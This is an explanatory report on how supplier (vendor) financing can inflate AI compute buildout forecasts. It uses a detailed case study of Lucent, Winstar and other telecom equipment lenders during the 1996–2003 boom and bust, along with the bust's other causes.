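# Vendor financing and the reliability of AI compute buildout forecasts

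## Vendor financing and what a compute forecast is built from

In vendor financing, a supplier helps a customer buy its products by lending part of the price, buying shares in the customer, or guaranteeing the customer's debts to a bank. Telecom equipment makers did this on a very large scale in the late 1990s and lost heavily when their customers failed. Chipmakers and cloud companies now back many buyers of AI hardware in similar ways.

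Vendor financing matters to people who forecast compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. They work largely from what companies buy, what contracts they sign and what they start to build, and sellers finance some of that activity.

### Vendor financing and its neighbours

Vendor financing takes two main forms, debt and equity, according to the Corporate Finance Institute, a training company. A buyer who borrows from a supplier often pays more interest than a bank would charge, because the supplier wants compensation for a higher risk of default, but the buyer keeps its bank credit free for other uses. The supplier gets the sale, and perhaps later ones, which it might otherwise lose to a rival willing to lend. Peterson's *Vendor finance*, a Euromoney article about the telecom lenders, quotes a McKinsey consultant who thought the lending rational "to some extent" for firms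 competing to win the next generation of equipment sales.

*Trade credit*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, defines ordinary trade credit as buying goods or services on account without immediate payment, and classes it as short-term finance. Payment is usually due within 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the payments company Square. A buyer on those terms has to pay long before a new data center could earn back its cost, so the supplier is relying on money the buyer already has, whereas a supplier that lends for five years is relying on the buyer's business plan to succeed.

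The finance arms of car and aircraft makers are a closer comparison. Ford Credit lends people money to buy Fords, which fits the definition of vendor financing exactly. But its loans go to many households, most of which won't get into financial trouble at the same time, and it can easily resell a car if a borrower stops paying. Aircraft makers have fewer customers, though a lender can repossess a jet and lease it to another airline. Lenders have less protection with AI hardware because there are few big buyers, those buyers depend on the same market, and the equipment ages quickly. CFA Institute's *The Two AI Stories* (2025) puts the life of data center equipment at perhaps five years.

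Round-tripping means sham sales that a company makes to inflate its revenue. In a review of five years of enforcement cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described these deals as simultaneous, pre-arranged sales, often of the same product, that create a false impression of business. One case resembles vendor financing. The SEC alleged that Unify, a software company, invested in other firms, which then spent most or all of the money on Unify's products. In other instances, Unify gave customers the funds with no reasonable expectation of repayment. Unify overstated its quarterly revenue by 61% to 150%. In a later case, the SEC (2005) alleged that AOL Time Warner had given customers the means to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought, and had typically disguised each arrangement as two or more separate deals.

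The path of the money, then, doesn't tell an honest deal from a sham. What does is whether the supplier really expects its money back, whether the customer has a use for the goods, and whether investors can see the arrangement. The economist Noah Smith treats the choice between round-tripping and vendor financing as a central question about AI companies' deals with one another, in Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*

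Whether a deal is legal matters less to a compute forecaster than to an investor, because a chip that a customer buys with the chipmaker's loan exists and runs whatever anyone's motive was. The SEC's complaint about AOL contains a test that also applies to lawful, fully disclosed deals, which is whether the customer would have bought without the seller's help. Supplier-backed demand means orders that would be smaller, later or absent without the supplier's own money or guarantee. Independent demand means orders that buyers pay for with money from end users, their other earnings, or investors and lenders who have no support from the supplier.

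### A $100 million sale

Suppose a supplier sells equipment for $100 million and lends the buyer $80 million of the price. If the supplier has good reason to expect repayment, it may book the full $100 million as revenue, even though only $20 million has come from outside the company.

The buyer then fails, and the supplier recovers 20% of the loan, or $16 million, and loses the other $64 million. It also loses the repeat order, which it may already have expanded a factory to fill.

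The default's effect on the supplier depends on what the equipment cost to make. The supplier has collected $36 million in all, so if production cost $60 million, it has lost $24 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Methodology* for chip sales that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, earns a gross margin of about 75% on them. At that margin, the equipment cost $25 million to make, and the supplier is $11 million ahead even after the default. This assumes that no other customer would have paid cash for the same equipment. If one would have, the supplier gave up a cash sale by making the loan. A supplier with such margins can survive many bad loans, but that doesn't make next year's orders any more certain.

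The amount of demand that depended on the supplier's loan can differ widely from the $80 million it lent. If a bank would have lent the same sum on similar terms, the buyer would have placed the order anyway, and nearly all of it was independent of the loan. If the buyer had $20 million and no other lender, $80 million of the order depended on the loan. If that buyer also had no use for a smaller facility, the whole $100 million did. Forecasters can't observe what the buyer would have ordered without the loan, so they have to infer it, for example from what other lenders were offering at the time.

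### Who pays whom

Smith summarises the AI supply chain as running from chipmakers to cloud providers to AI companies. Payments run the other way.

The payments start with end users, the people and businesses who pay for AI products. Their money goes to a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a lab spends more than its users pay, investors make up the difference. The lab uses the money to rent compute, and this spending has grown quickly. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

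The rent goes to a cloud company. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers, and they can pay for hardware with earnings from their other large businesses. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips and often borrows to buy them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

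The cloud company pays a data center developer to secure land and power and construct the building. It also buys processors from the chipmaker that designs them, sometimes through firms that assemble servers. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models. Hardware accounts for most of the cost of a new site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking data centers uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of power available to computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the facility, land and utility works.

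Lenders can provide money at almost any point in the chain. AI-related borrowing was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

Demand is independent when it is paid for with money from users and outside investors, but with vendor financing, the supplier funds some of the demand for its own products. In many of the deals that Smith describes, a company buys stock in its customer, and the customer spends the cash on the company's products. The best-known case is Nvidia's September 2025 agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling data centers with Nvidia chips. Circular financing is the general name for an arrangement in which a supplier's money or credit support reaches a customer and returns to the supplier as sales. The supplier doesn't have to be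 a chipmaker. It can also be a hyperscaler that invests in a lab and then rents servers to it.

### What a forecaster predicts, and from what

A compute forecast predicts how much computing capacity will exist by some date, and often who will own it and who will use it. Dean (2025) predicts all three in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Dean measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its processing power, and predicts that it will grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Dean also expects the leading lab's share of that stock to grow 1.5 times a year. Together, these rates imply that the lab's compute will grow about 3.4 times a year, so an error in either rate would also distort the forecast of the lab's compute, the figure that matters most for the strongest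 models.

Other forecasts use different units. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI data center capacity will grow from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. S&P Global (2026) projects that yearly revenue from AI infrastructure will rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. It builds that projection from the supply side, partly from interviews with 163 vendors, and then checks it against surveys of users.

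The usual raw materials are chip sales, spending plans, signed contracts and announced sites. Supplier money can get into every one of them.

**Chip sales** show how much hardware exists and how fast the total is growing. Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has shipped, so Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue among chip models and then divides by an estimated price. At $25,000 each, roughly the average that Nvidia's own figures imply for its Hopper generation, the $100 million sale in the example becomes 4,000 chips. That count is correct whether or not the buyer borrowed $80 million from the supplier, but extrapolating from chip sales is riskier. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Anyone who extends that trend assumes that buyers will keep finding the money, including whatever part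 of it has been coming from suppliers. Epoch AI says the main aim of its *AI Chip Sales* data is to understand AI progress, not to provide industry or financial analysis.

**Spending plans** extend a forecast by about a year. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers, enough for about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at about $23,000 each. A hyperscaler like Microsoft can pay for much of this out of its own earnings, but its demand may still not be independent. How much a hyperscaler wants to build depends partly on how much the labs promise to rent, and those promises may depend on money that the same hyperscaler invested in the labs. The link is more direct for a neocloud, whose budget can include a chipmaker's equity investment.

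**Signed contracts** extend further into the future, and a forecaster may treat a commitment such as OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle as future demand. A supplier's backing can enable a customer to sign such a contract. According to CFA Institute, suppliers take stakes or extend credit, customers commit to several years of purchases, and those commitments encourage banks and private lenders to extend more credit. A bank that lends only because of a contract made possible by the supplier is relying indirectly on the supplier's support, even if the bank's money looks independent. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations had passed $3 trillion by November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026), and he warned that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who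 bears the losses.

Forecasters can use **announced sites** as evidence. Epoch AI studies satellite images, permits and company statements, but it lists a planned data center only after construction has started, so most of its data looks only two or three years ahead. Europe 2031 includes projects that companies have only announced when it estimates Europe's share, and cautions that some may never be built. A lender may fund a site because a supplier has guaranteed the loan. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment on the roof but not who guaranteed the loan, and Epoch AI sometimes can't even tell which company will use the building.

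Some forecasters try to avoid relying on demand by estimating how many chips factories can make. Dean did this for the world total and concluded that advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) and the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year. Trouble with customers' finances can still affect this estimate, because Dean based it partly on the demand expected by TSMC, which does most of the packaging, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of the memory. Manufacturers decide how much capacity to add by looking at their orders, including supplier-backed ones.

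The inputs also overlap. A chipmaker's investment in a lab can help the lab sign with a cloud company, which then raises its spending plan, breaks ground on a site and orders chips. A forecaster who sees sales, budgets, contracts and construction all rising together may count them as four independent pieces of evidence when one investment led to all of them.

A compute forecast should account for supplier financing in three estimates. The first is available compute, or how much of the capacity that companies have ordered and announced would still arrive on time if suppliers stopped financing their customers. The second is scaling timelines, the dates by which labs can train and run models with a given amount of compute, and how far a shortfall would delay them. The third is access to hardware, or which labs would keep theirs. A loss of financing can affect one of these much more than another.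 If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its chips still work, so the world's total compute might barely change while the lab that was renting them loses its place to a richer tenant.

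## How supplier loans inflated telecom equipment orders, 1996–2003

In the late 1990s many new phone and internet carriers built networks before they had enough customers to pay for them. They bought equipment from manufacturers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco, which often lent them the money. When the carriers failed in 2000 and 2001, the manufacturers lost the loans and future orders.

Lucent's lending is the best documented, because a bankruptcy trustee and the SEC both sued the company. AT&T created Lucent in 1996 by spinning off its equipment business and Bell Labs. *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) reports that Lucent's sales grew by more than 17% a year between 1995 and 1999. By 1999, Lucent was the largest telecom equipment company in the world.

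### How loans produced growth

A new carrier had to spend heavily before it could earn much, and banks and bond investors wouldn't always cover the full cost. In 1998, Lucent's head of customer finance for North America said vendor finance was usually "the lender of last resort" for start-up wireless carriers (RCR Wireless, *Vendors under constraints to fund carriers*). She said Lucent also made subsidised loans to established phone companies. Those companies could have borrowed elsewhere, so the start-ups' orders depended more on Lucent's loans.

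Lucent's sales staff wanted the start-ups' orders because investors expected double-digit growth. Treasury & Risk (2002), a magazine for corporate finance staff, reported that the sales department largely controlled loan approvals, and that if someone in finance rejected a deal, sales staff often appealed to increasingly senior executives until one approved it. Competition added to the pressure to lend. In eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001), a consultant called lending "table stakes" for the equipment business.

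Lucent could usually record a sale when it delivered the equipment, even if the carrier wouldn't repay the loan for years. Over the two fiscal years ending September 30, 2000, it reported earning $3.8 billion from its continuing businesses, while its operations used $2.3 billion in cash (Lucent Technologies, *Form 10-K*, 2001). Much of the difference came from unpaid customer bills and growing inventories.

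Over those two fiscal years, Lucent covered the shortfall with about $2.1 billion that employees paid to exercise stock options and about $4.3 billion in new debt. Both sources depended on investors' confidence in Lucent's growth, which its loans to customers were helping to produce. Lucent first sold its shares in April 1996 at a split-adjusted $6.38, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and they reached $84.19 in the last quarter of 1999.

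### How much the manufacturers lent

A commitment is the amount a supplier has promised to lend, and it can be much larger than the drawn amount, which is what the customer has borrowed. Lucent, for example, extended a $1.35 billion credit line to Leap Wireless, but Leap owed only $111 million in April 2001, according to eWeek.

The $8.1 billion most often given for Lucent's lending was its total commitments on September 30, 2000, made up of $6.7 billion in loans and $1.4 billion in guarantees of customers' debts to others. Customers had drawn only $2.0 billion of it. They could have drawn another $3.9 billion immediately, but the remaining $2.2 billion wasn't yet available. A year before, Lucent had committed about $7.5 billion and customers had drawn $1.9 billion, according to an earlier filing quoted in *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001), a note to investors by a New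 Jersey accountant.

eWeek reported instead that Lucent had committed $5.7 billion "last year", meaning 2000. That number doesn't match any line in Lucent's table of commitments for September 2000. Lucent had cut its commitments to just over $5.5 billion by June 2001, so they must have passed through $5.7 billion on the way down, and the magazine may have attached a 2001 figure to the wrong year. For the peak, $8.1 billion is the better number, as long as nobody takes it for money that Lucent had paid out.

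The $2.0 billion counts only what customers owed on the last day of the fiscal year, so it understates the sales Lucent had financed. Lucent tried to sell its customer loans to banks and other investors, and some customers refinanced. One of them, Winstar, had repaid $1.2 billion four months before the fiscal year ended.

The figures for Nortel and Cisco are less certain. According to eWeek, Nortel's chief executive put its commitments at $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 and $2.8 billion three months later. Cisco had offered customers $1.1 billion by April 2001, out of $2 billion it had available for the year, and most of this was leasing. The investor Tunguz writes that Nortel extended $3.1 billion, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and that Cisco promised $2.4 billion. These commitments changed quickly, so the totals may differ only because they refer to different dates.

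### Winstar

Winstar sold local and long-distance phone service and was building an international broadband network. Most of what outsiders know about its dealings with Lucent comes from the court case that followed Winstar's bankruptcy. The trial judge in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc* (Rosenthal, 2005) heard 39 witnesses over 21 days. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reviewed his findings in *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009). By then, the two sides agreed on the relevant facts and disputed only how the law applied to them.

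In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured on nearly everything Winstar owned. A supply agreement made at the same time required Winstar to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. Winstar faced surcharges if it missed the quota, but these came to at most $3 million a year, and Lucent didn't impose the penalties it was entitled to. Winstar's need for credit gave Lucent much more power over it than the quota did.

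The credit also had to cover Winstar's purchases from other companies when Lucent couldn't supply suitable equipment or services. Lucent hired a Winstar subsidiary as a subcontractor to build the network and paid the subsidiary's invoices, so it was paying some of Winstar's own construction costs.

In May 2000 Winstar repaid the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent, using money from a new $1.15 billion loan from a group of banks and from the almost $1 billion in equity and $1.6 billion in public debt it had already raised. To a lender, this would have looked like a good repayment record, but Winstar had relied on outside funding to repay Lucent and would need more. At the same time, Lucent opened a second $2 billion credit line, this one with a limit of $1 billion outstanding at once.

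The new agreement gave Lucent several ways to put pressure on Winstar. Winstar couldn't spend more than $1.3 billion a year on its network. If it owed Lucent more than $500 million, Lucent could demand that it refinance the debt. Any increase in the bank loan had to go to Lucent.

Winstar bought, on average, eight times as much Lucent equipment in the last month of a quarter as in other months. It never needed some of this equipment, and some never left Lucent's warehouse. Rosenthal found that Lucent had got Winstar to cooperate by repeatedly threatening to stop lending to the company and to stop paying the subsidiary for work it had already done.

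The most extreme deal came in September 2000, as Lucent's fiscal year was ending. Lucent proposed to sell Winstar $25 million of software, and in less than nine days the deal grew to $135 million. Lucent knew that Winstar's executives were protesting that they were out of money. Rosenthal found that less than $20 million of the software was of any value to Winstar. So that Winstar could pay, Lucent granted it credits that would arrive before the software bill came due, and the two companies dated the paperwork so that the credits appeared to belong to the following fiscal year. The money went from Lucent to Winstar and back, and Lucent booked nearly all of the price as revenue.

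According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2005), the Winstar executive who negotiated the deal knew how badly Lucent needed the revenue and used this to get very favourable terms. Winstar may therefore have been less of a victim than the trial judge thought. On either account, the order was so large because Lucent needed revenue, so its size doesn't show how much software Winstar wanted.

These purchases pushed Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million, which allowed Lucent to send a refinancing notice. Rosenthal called such a notice "the equivalent of a financial death knell". Lucent waited until Winstar had raised more money from others. Siemens, a rival equipment maker, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million, and Winstar asked Lucent for permission to keep at least half. Lucent refused and threatened to cut off further loans. On December 7, 2000, the day the Siemens loan closed, Winstar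 sent Lucent $188.2 million.

Lucent then refused to pay about $62 million for work that Winstar's subsidiary did between January and March 2001. In April, Winstar missed interest payments of about $75 million, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion, Gregson reported in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (2001).

The appeal was mainly about the December payment. A bankruptcy trustee can usually recover payments made to a creditor in the 90 days before bankruptcy, but can go back a year if the creditor was an "insider". Lucent argued that a creditor was an insider only if it ran the debtor's daily operations, and that it had merely driven a hard bargain. Sloviter accepted part of this argument, ruling that a creditor needs actual control, or something close to it, to count as a "person in control", one of the kinds of insider the law lists. But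 she ruled that a creditor can also be an insider without such control if it has a close relationship with the debtor and the two aren't dealing at arm's length.

Lucent met that test because it had been able to make Winstar buy things it didn't need. Insisting on repayment alone wouldn't have been enough. The trustee could therefore recover the $188.2 million. The trial judge found that Lucent controlled Winstar, but the appeals court didn't have to settle that question.

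### When the loans stopped

Lucent became more selective about lending in late 2000. Its revenue for the quarter that ended in December was 26% lower than a year earlier, and its chief financial officer partly blamed the new lending policy, InternetNews reported. She also cited a reorganisation of the sales force and unprofitable business that Lucent had turned down, but her statement is still direct evidence from the company that some of its orders had depended on its loans.

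Carriers were also losing access to other capital, and more of them failed. The Australian carrier One.Tel collapsed in May 2001, when Lucent had almost finished building the company's mobile network, and Lucent ended up owning it. Three customers, including Winstar and One.Tel, accounted for about $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion that Lucent set aside for bad debts and customer loans that year.

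During fiscal 2001 Lucent cut its total customer financing commitments from $8.1 billion to $5.3 billion, but the amount customers had drawn rose from $2.0 billion to $3.0 billion. Customers can keep drawing on existing commitments after a supplier stops offering new credit, and they are most likely to do so when nobody else will lend to them. By September 2001 Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion to cover losses on the $3.0 billion, so it expected to lose about 70% of what customers had drawn.

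Nortel fared no better with NETtel, a carrier to which it had given $150 million in credit. NETtel went bankrupt in October 2000, and two months later the best offer for its assets was $21.4 million, about 14% of the credit line. The earlier example of a $100 million sale assumed a 20% recovery. Nortel may also have had to share the proceeds with other creditors.

Lucent soon had trouble borrowing for itself. It used $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of 2000, and its new treasurer found that nobody had been talking to its banks, Treasury & Risk reported. She negotiated a $6.5 billion credit facility in February 2001. By August, all three major rating agencies had lowered Lucent's debt below investment grade, and it could no longer sell commercial paper, the short-term debt it had relied on. Its shares had fallen as low as $5.04.

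The table covers Lucent's continuing businesses. The amount drawn in 1999 comes from Redfield, and the other figures come from Lucent's filings, including its *Annual Report 2002* (2002).

| Fiscal year, $ billion | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27.0 | 28.9 | 21.3 | about 12 |
| Profit or loss | 2.4 | 1.4 | −14.2 | −11.8 |
| Charge for bad debts and customer loans | 0.07 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
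| Customer loans and guarantees drawn at year end | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Lucent's charges for bad debts and customer loans came to $3.5 billion over fiscal 2001 and 2002. In fiscal 2003 it recovered a net $223 million, mostly by settling debts it had already written down to zero. The loss of orders was much larger, and Lucent's yearly revenue fell by more than $16 billion between fiscal 2000 and 2002.

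Not all of those lost orders had depended on loans. Lucent's US revenue fell by $6.1 billion in fiscal 2001, and the company attributed about half of this to its largest customers. The rest came mainly from competitive local exchange carriers, start-ups that competed with established local phone companies. The start-ups therefore accounted for about $3 billion, or 40% of the $7.6 billion fall in Lucent's worldwide revenue. This share only roughly indicates how much demand the loans had supported. It is too high if many of the start-ups were buying with money that didn't come from suppliers, and it leaves out foreign borrowers such as One.Tel. AT&T, which had little need for supplier loans, cut its purchases by $1.7 billion, and much of the wider fall had other causes, such as overbuilding across the industry.

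Cecilia Ricci, a finance professor who studied the loans, told Treasury & Risk that they had caused more than half of Lucent's problems. That share is hard to derive from the accounts. The $2.2 billion charge was about an eighth of Lucent's $19.0 billion operating loss in fiscal 2001, and Lucent wrote off $3.7 billion on a single acquisition, the optical equipment maker Chromatis. The figures fit better with Lazonick and March's argument that Lucent had grown mainly because of its advantages as an established supplier, and that strategic mistakes and financial excesses then made its decline worse.

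Lucent had 106,000 employees at the start of 2001 and 77,000 by September. In fiscal 2006, just before Alcatel took it over, it had 29,800 employees and $8.8 billion in revenue, according to Lazonick and March. They compare that revenue with $38.3 billion in fiscal 1999, but the earlier figure includes businesses that Lucent later sold or spun off. The businesses it still counted as its own in 2001 brought in $27.0 billion in fiscal 1999.

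### Bad loans and false revenue

Lending to a weak customer is lawful, and the fraud case against Lucent mostly concerned how the company recorded revenue, not its loans to customers. In May 2004 the SEC (2004) charged Lucent and ten people over $1.148 billion of revenue that it said the company had improperly recorded in fiscal 2000. According to the SEC, Lucent had booked $511 million too early and should not have booked the other $637 million that year at all. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Two former executives settled the remaining claims against them in 2010, also without admitting or denying them.

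Several of the largest deals in the SEC's complaint against Lucent were sales to two distributors, Anixter and Graybar. The SEC alleged that Lucent's sales executives had secretly promised to take back anything the distributors couldn't resell. When an Anixter executive asked for the promise in writing, Lucent's head of North American sales refused and gave it orally. She then told Lucent's chief accountant that no promise existed. In December 2000 Lucent agreed to take back $352 million of unsold equipment.

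Supplier loans and distributor returns would distort a count of working equipment in different ways. A carrier that borrowed from Lucent would usually install what it bought, as One.Tel did, and the network remained when the carrier failed. Equipment that a distributor returned had never been part of a network, so a forecaster who counted it as installed would have overstated the equipment already in use as well as future demand.

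The $1.148 billion in false revenue was about 3% of Lucent's total sales. That total was around $34 billion, based on the $26.5 billion, or 78% of sales, for which the head of North American sales was responsible. The effect on profits was much larger. The Winstar software deal added only $125 million in revenue, but because it had no associated costs, it provided 26% of Lucent's pre-tax income for the quarter.

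Under the accounting rules of the time, suppliers should have delayed recording revenue from many of the sales they financed with weaker loans. A company could record revenue only if it had earned it and could be reasonably sure of collecting it. A sale to a start-up with no income except its supplier's loans would seem to fail that test. Lucent Technologies explained its policy in 2002. If it wasn't sure that it could collect a customer's debt or sell it to someone else, it delayed both the revenue and the cost. If it thought collecting or selling the debt was unlikely, it delayed the revenue but recorded the cost immediately. In the second case, a $100 million sale of equipment that cost $60 million to make would initially add $60 million in costs and no revenue.

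The weak point of the test was the phrase about selling the debt. During the boom, banks and investors were eager to lend to carriers, so a manufacturer could reasonably say that someone would buy the loan. Winstar's $1.2 billion repayment in May 2000 would have seemed to prove it. Easy credit therefore made doubtful borrowers look sound, and by the time the test began to fail, the equipment was already in place and the revenue already reported. In December 1999 the SEC issued new guidance on when companies could record revenue. Lucent adopted it in fiscal 2001 and took a one-time charge of only $68 million.

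The test also depended on honest judgement by people who knew the full terms. At Lucent, sales staff could bypass people who doubted a customer's credit, and the SEC alleged that some hid side agreements from the accountants. Even when the rule worked, it only changed when Lucent reported a sale, and Lucent could still make the loan and ship the equipment.

### What an outsider could have seen

Lucent disclosed the size of its lending before the collapse. Its annual filing for fiscal 1999 listed $7.1 billion in loan commitments, the $1.6 billion customers had drawn, and its guarantees. In January 2000, when its shares were still near their peak, Lucent said some customers had delayed orders because they were having trouble financing new equipment, according to Computerworld's *Lucent Profits Miss Lowered Analyst Estimates*.

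On October 10, 2000, Lucent lowered its profit forecast and cited credit concerns about new carriers as one of three equal causes. Its shares fell almost 23% in a day, Computerworld reported. On October 23 it removed its chief executive, according to CNNfn's *Lucent beats estimates* (2000). Its annual filing at the end of the year showed that customers were taking an average of 102 days to pay, 13 days longer than a year before, and that inventories had grown by 34% while revenue grew by 11%.

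Redfield had nearly all of this information on January 2, 2001. He copied out the loan commitments and the amounts drawn, and noted that the company had spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in. He wrote of the loans, "First glance, things look okay here." He rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk, with a five-year target of $43. The shares were trading at about $13 and lost more than half their value within six months.

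His reading was understandable. Customers had drawn only $2.0 billion, a small amount for a company with about $34 billion in sales, and they had drawn slightly less in loans than the year before. To see the danger, he would have needed to know who the borrowers were and what other sources of money they had. Lucent reported only its total lending, not how much each start-up owed or how much of Lucent's revenue came from borrowers.

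The borrowers' own accounts were more revealing. Ricci told eWeek that she looked at Winstar's balance sheet in 2000 and decided in about three hours that it had "absolutely no chance of survival". She said this after the bankruptcy, and investors had put billions of dollars into Winstar based on the same accounts. But Winstar was a public company, so anyone could have checked whether it could pay its debts without new loans. No filing would have shown an outsider the rush of orders at the end of each quarter, the threats behind them or the post-dated letters.

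Lucent's own revenue forecast was far too high, even though the company could see all of its loans and orders. In October 2000 it expected revenue for the new quarter to be about 7% lower than a year earlier, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter*, but revenue fell by 26%.

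## What else caused the telecom bust, and why forecasts missed it

Lucent's yearly revenue fell by about 58% between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2002, and its US customers cut their capital spending by about as much. Capital spending by listed telecom carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell 60% to $49 billion in 2002, according to *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004). If Lucent's own loans had been the main reason for its decline, its sales should have fallen much further than its customers' spending did. Loans from all the suppliers together could still have inflated that spending, but so could deregulation, new technology, eager investors, fraud and a false belief about internet traffic.

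### Deregulation, fiber and duplicated networks

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, point mainly to changes in technology and regulation, which they say set off the boom in 1997 and made the industry's future so uncertain that market forecasts turned out badly wrong.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone service to new competitors. Many start-ups entered, hoping to lease lines and equipment from the established local companies. Doms found that these start-ups' capital spending fell by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002, so the Act has a clear link to some of the worst overbuilding. At a hearing in July 2002, Senator John McCain, who had opposed the Act, cited experts who thought it might be the root of the whole collapse (transcript in Senate Commerce Committee, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006).

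The Act is a weaker explanation for the long-distance fiber networks, where Doms found the largest rise and the largest fall in spending. A US law also can't easily explain overbuilding abroad. At the same hearing, Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described companies around the world going deep into debt to build nearly identical networks.

The new technology was dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colors of light down one glass fiber at once. In 1996 a leading system carried eight channels and 20 gigabits per second. By 2000 some carried 160 channels and 400 gigabits per second. Carriers were also laying far more fiber. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T's research labs, reports that fiber-miles in US long-distance networks grew fivefold between the end of 1997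 and the end of 2001, and the capacity of each fiber grew 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Doms's figures imply a smaller technical gain, 20-fold between 1996 and 2000. Even that would mean capacity grew 100-fold, 25 times as much as demand. On either estimate, the extra fiber alone would have roughly matched the growth in demand, and better equipment at the ends of the fiber turned a modest surplus into a glut.

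Carriers also duplicated each other's routes. Ten companies had nationwide fiber networks by 2000, up from four in 1990. Chicago and Minneapolis each had 20 long-haul carriers, compared with about five a decade earlier. Doms gives reasons why a sensible company might have built anyway. A network that reaches 20 cities is worth more than two that reach ten each, and the first company to finish might win the market. Once a trench is open, extra strands of fiber cost little, so unused strands don't prove that a company planned badly.

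The carriers' plans made less sense when added together. If ten carriers each expect to win a fifth of the traffic, together they will build twice what the market needs, even if all ten forecast total traffic correctly.

Fraud's role in the bust is harder to determine. Ernest Hollings, who chaired the hearing, said WorldCom, the second-largest US long-distance company, had faked $3.8 billion of profits and earnings. Powell thought most of the deception came late, when companies were trying to hide that revenue had fallen short. McCain argued that executives had exaggerated demand much earlier, to push up share prices. Both may be right, and false profits probably kept investors putting money in for longer. But fraud better explains why investors learned of the problems late than why 20 carriers were competing in Chicago.

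### How much falling prices explain

Doms tested how much of the boom in business spending on computers, software and communications equipment ordinary economics could explain. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, which estimates how much of this equipment profit-maximizing companies would want. The answer depends largely on the "user cost", or what it costs to use a piece of equipment for a year:

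user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − rate of price change)

Falling prices affect the user cost of a computer in two ways. The owner of a $1,000 computer loses $200 if prices drop 20% in a year, but the next computer is cheaper to buy. Overall, the user cost of information technology fell by more than 7% a year in the late 1990s, and the model predicted that companies would buy much more of it.

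From 1994 to 1998 the model's target for investment, adjusted for prices, grew by 24.4% a year, and actual investment grew by 25.2%. The model predicted growth of 14.7% in 1999, but investment grew by 20.5%. It predicted growth of 7.9% in 2001, but investment fell by 7.8%. Falling prices can therefore explain nearly all of the growth up to 1998 and most of it in 1999, but none of the crash.

Doms then used carriers' capital budgets and government data on what such companies buy to estimate their part in the crash. He concluded that their technology spending fell by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the drop across all US businesses. The exact share is uncertain because Doms assumed that carriers cut capital spending by 20% that year, while company accounts showed a cut of 25% and Census Bureau data only 7%. He says that carriers had an outsized role under a wide range of assumptions.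 The failure of dot-com companies mattered less, and replacing equipment ahead of the year 2000 had little effect, so the problem was concentrated in telecom.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many carriers and investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. It had done so for a short time. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) puts traffic on US internet backbones at 16 terabytes a month in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996, a doubling about every 112 days. Growth then slowed to roughly one doubling a year, as Coffman and Odlyzko had already found in early 1998. They use "doubling" loosely, for growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, but even 150% is far below the more than 1,000% that the popular figure implies.

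The claim continued to circulate long after traffic had stopped growing that fast. Odlyzko (2010) traced part of its path in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers. In April 1998, the US Commerce Department attributed an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. The department's source was a paper by the software company Inktomi, which had taken the number from Mike O'Dell of UUNet.

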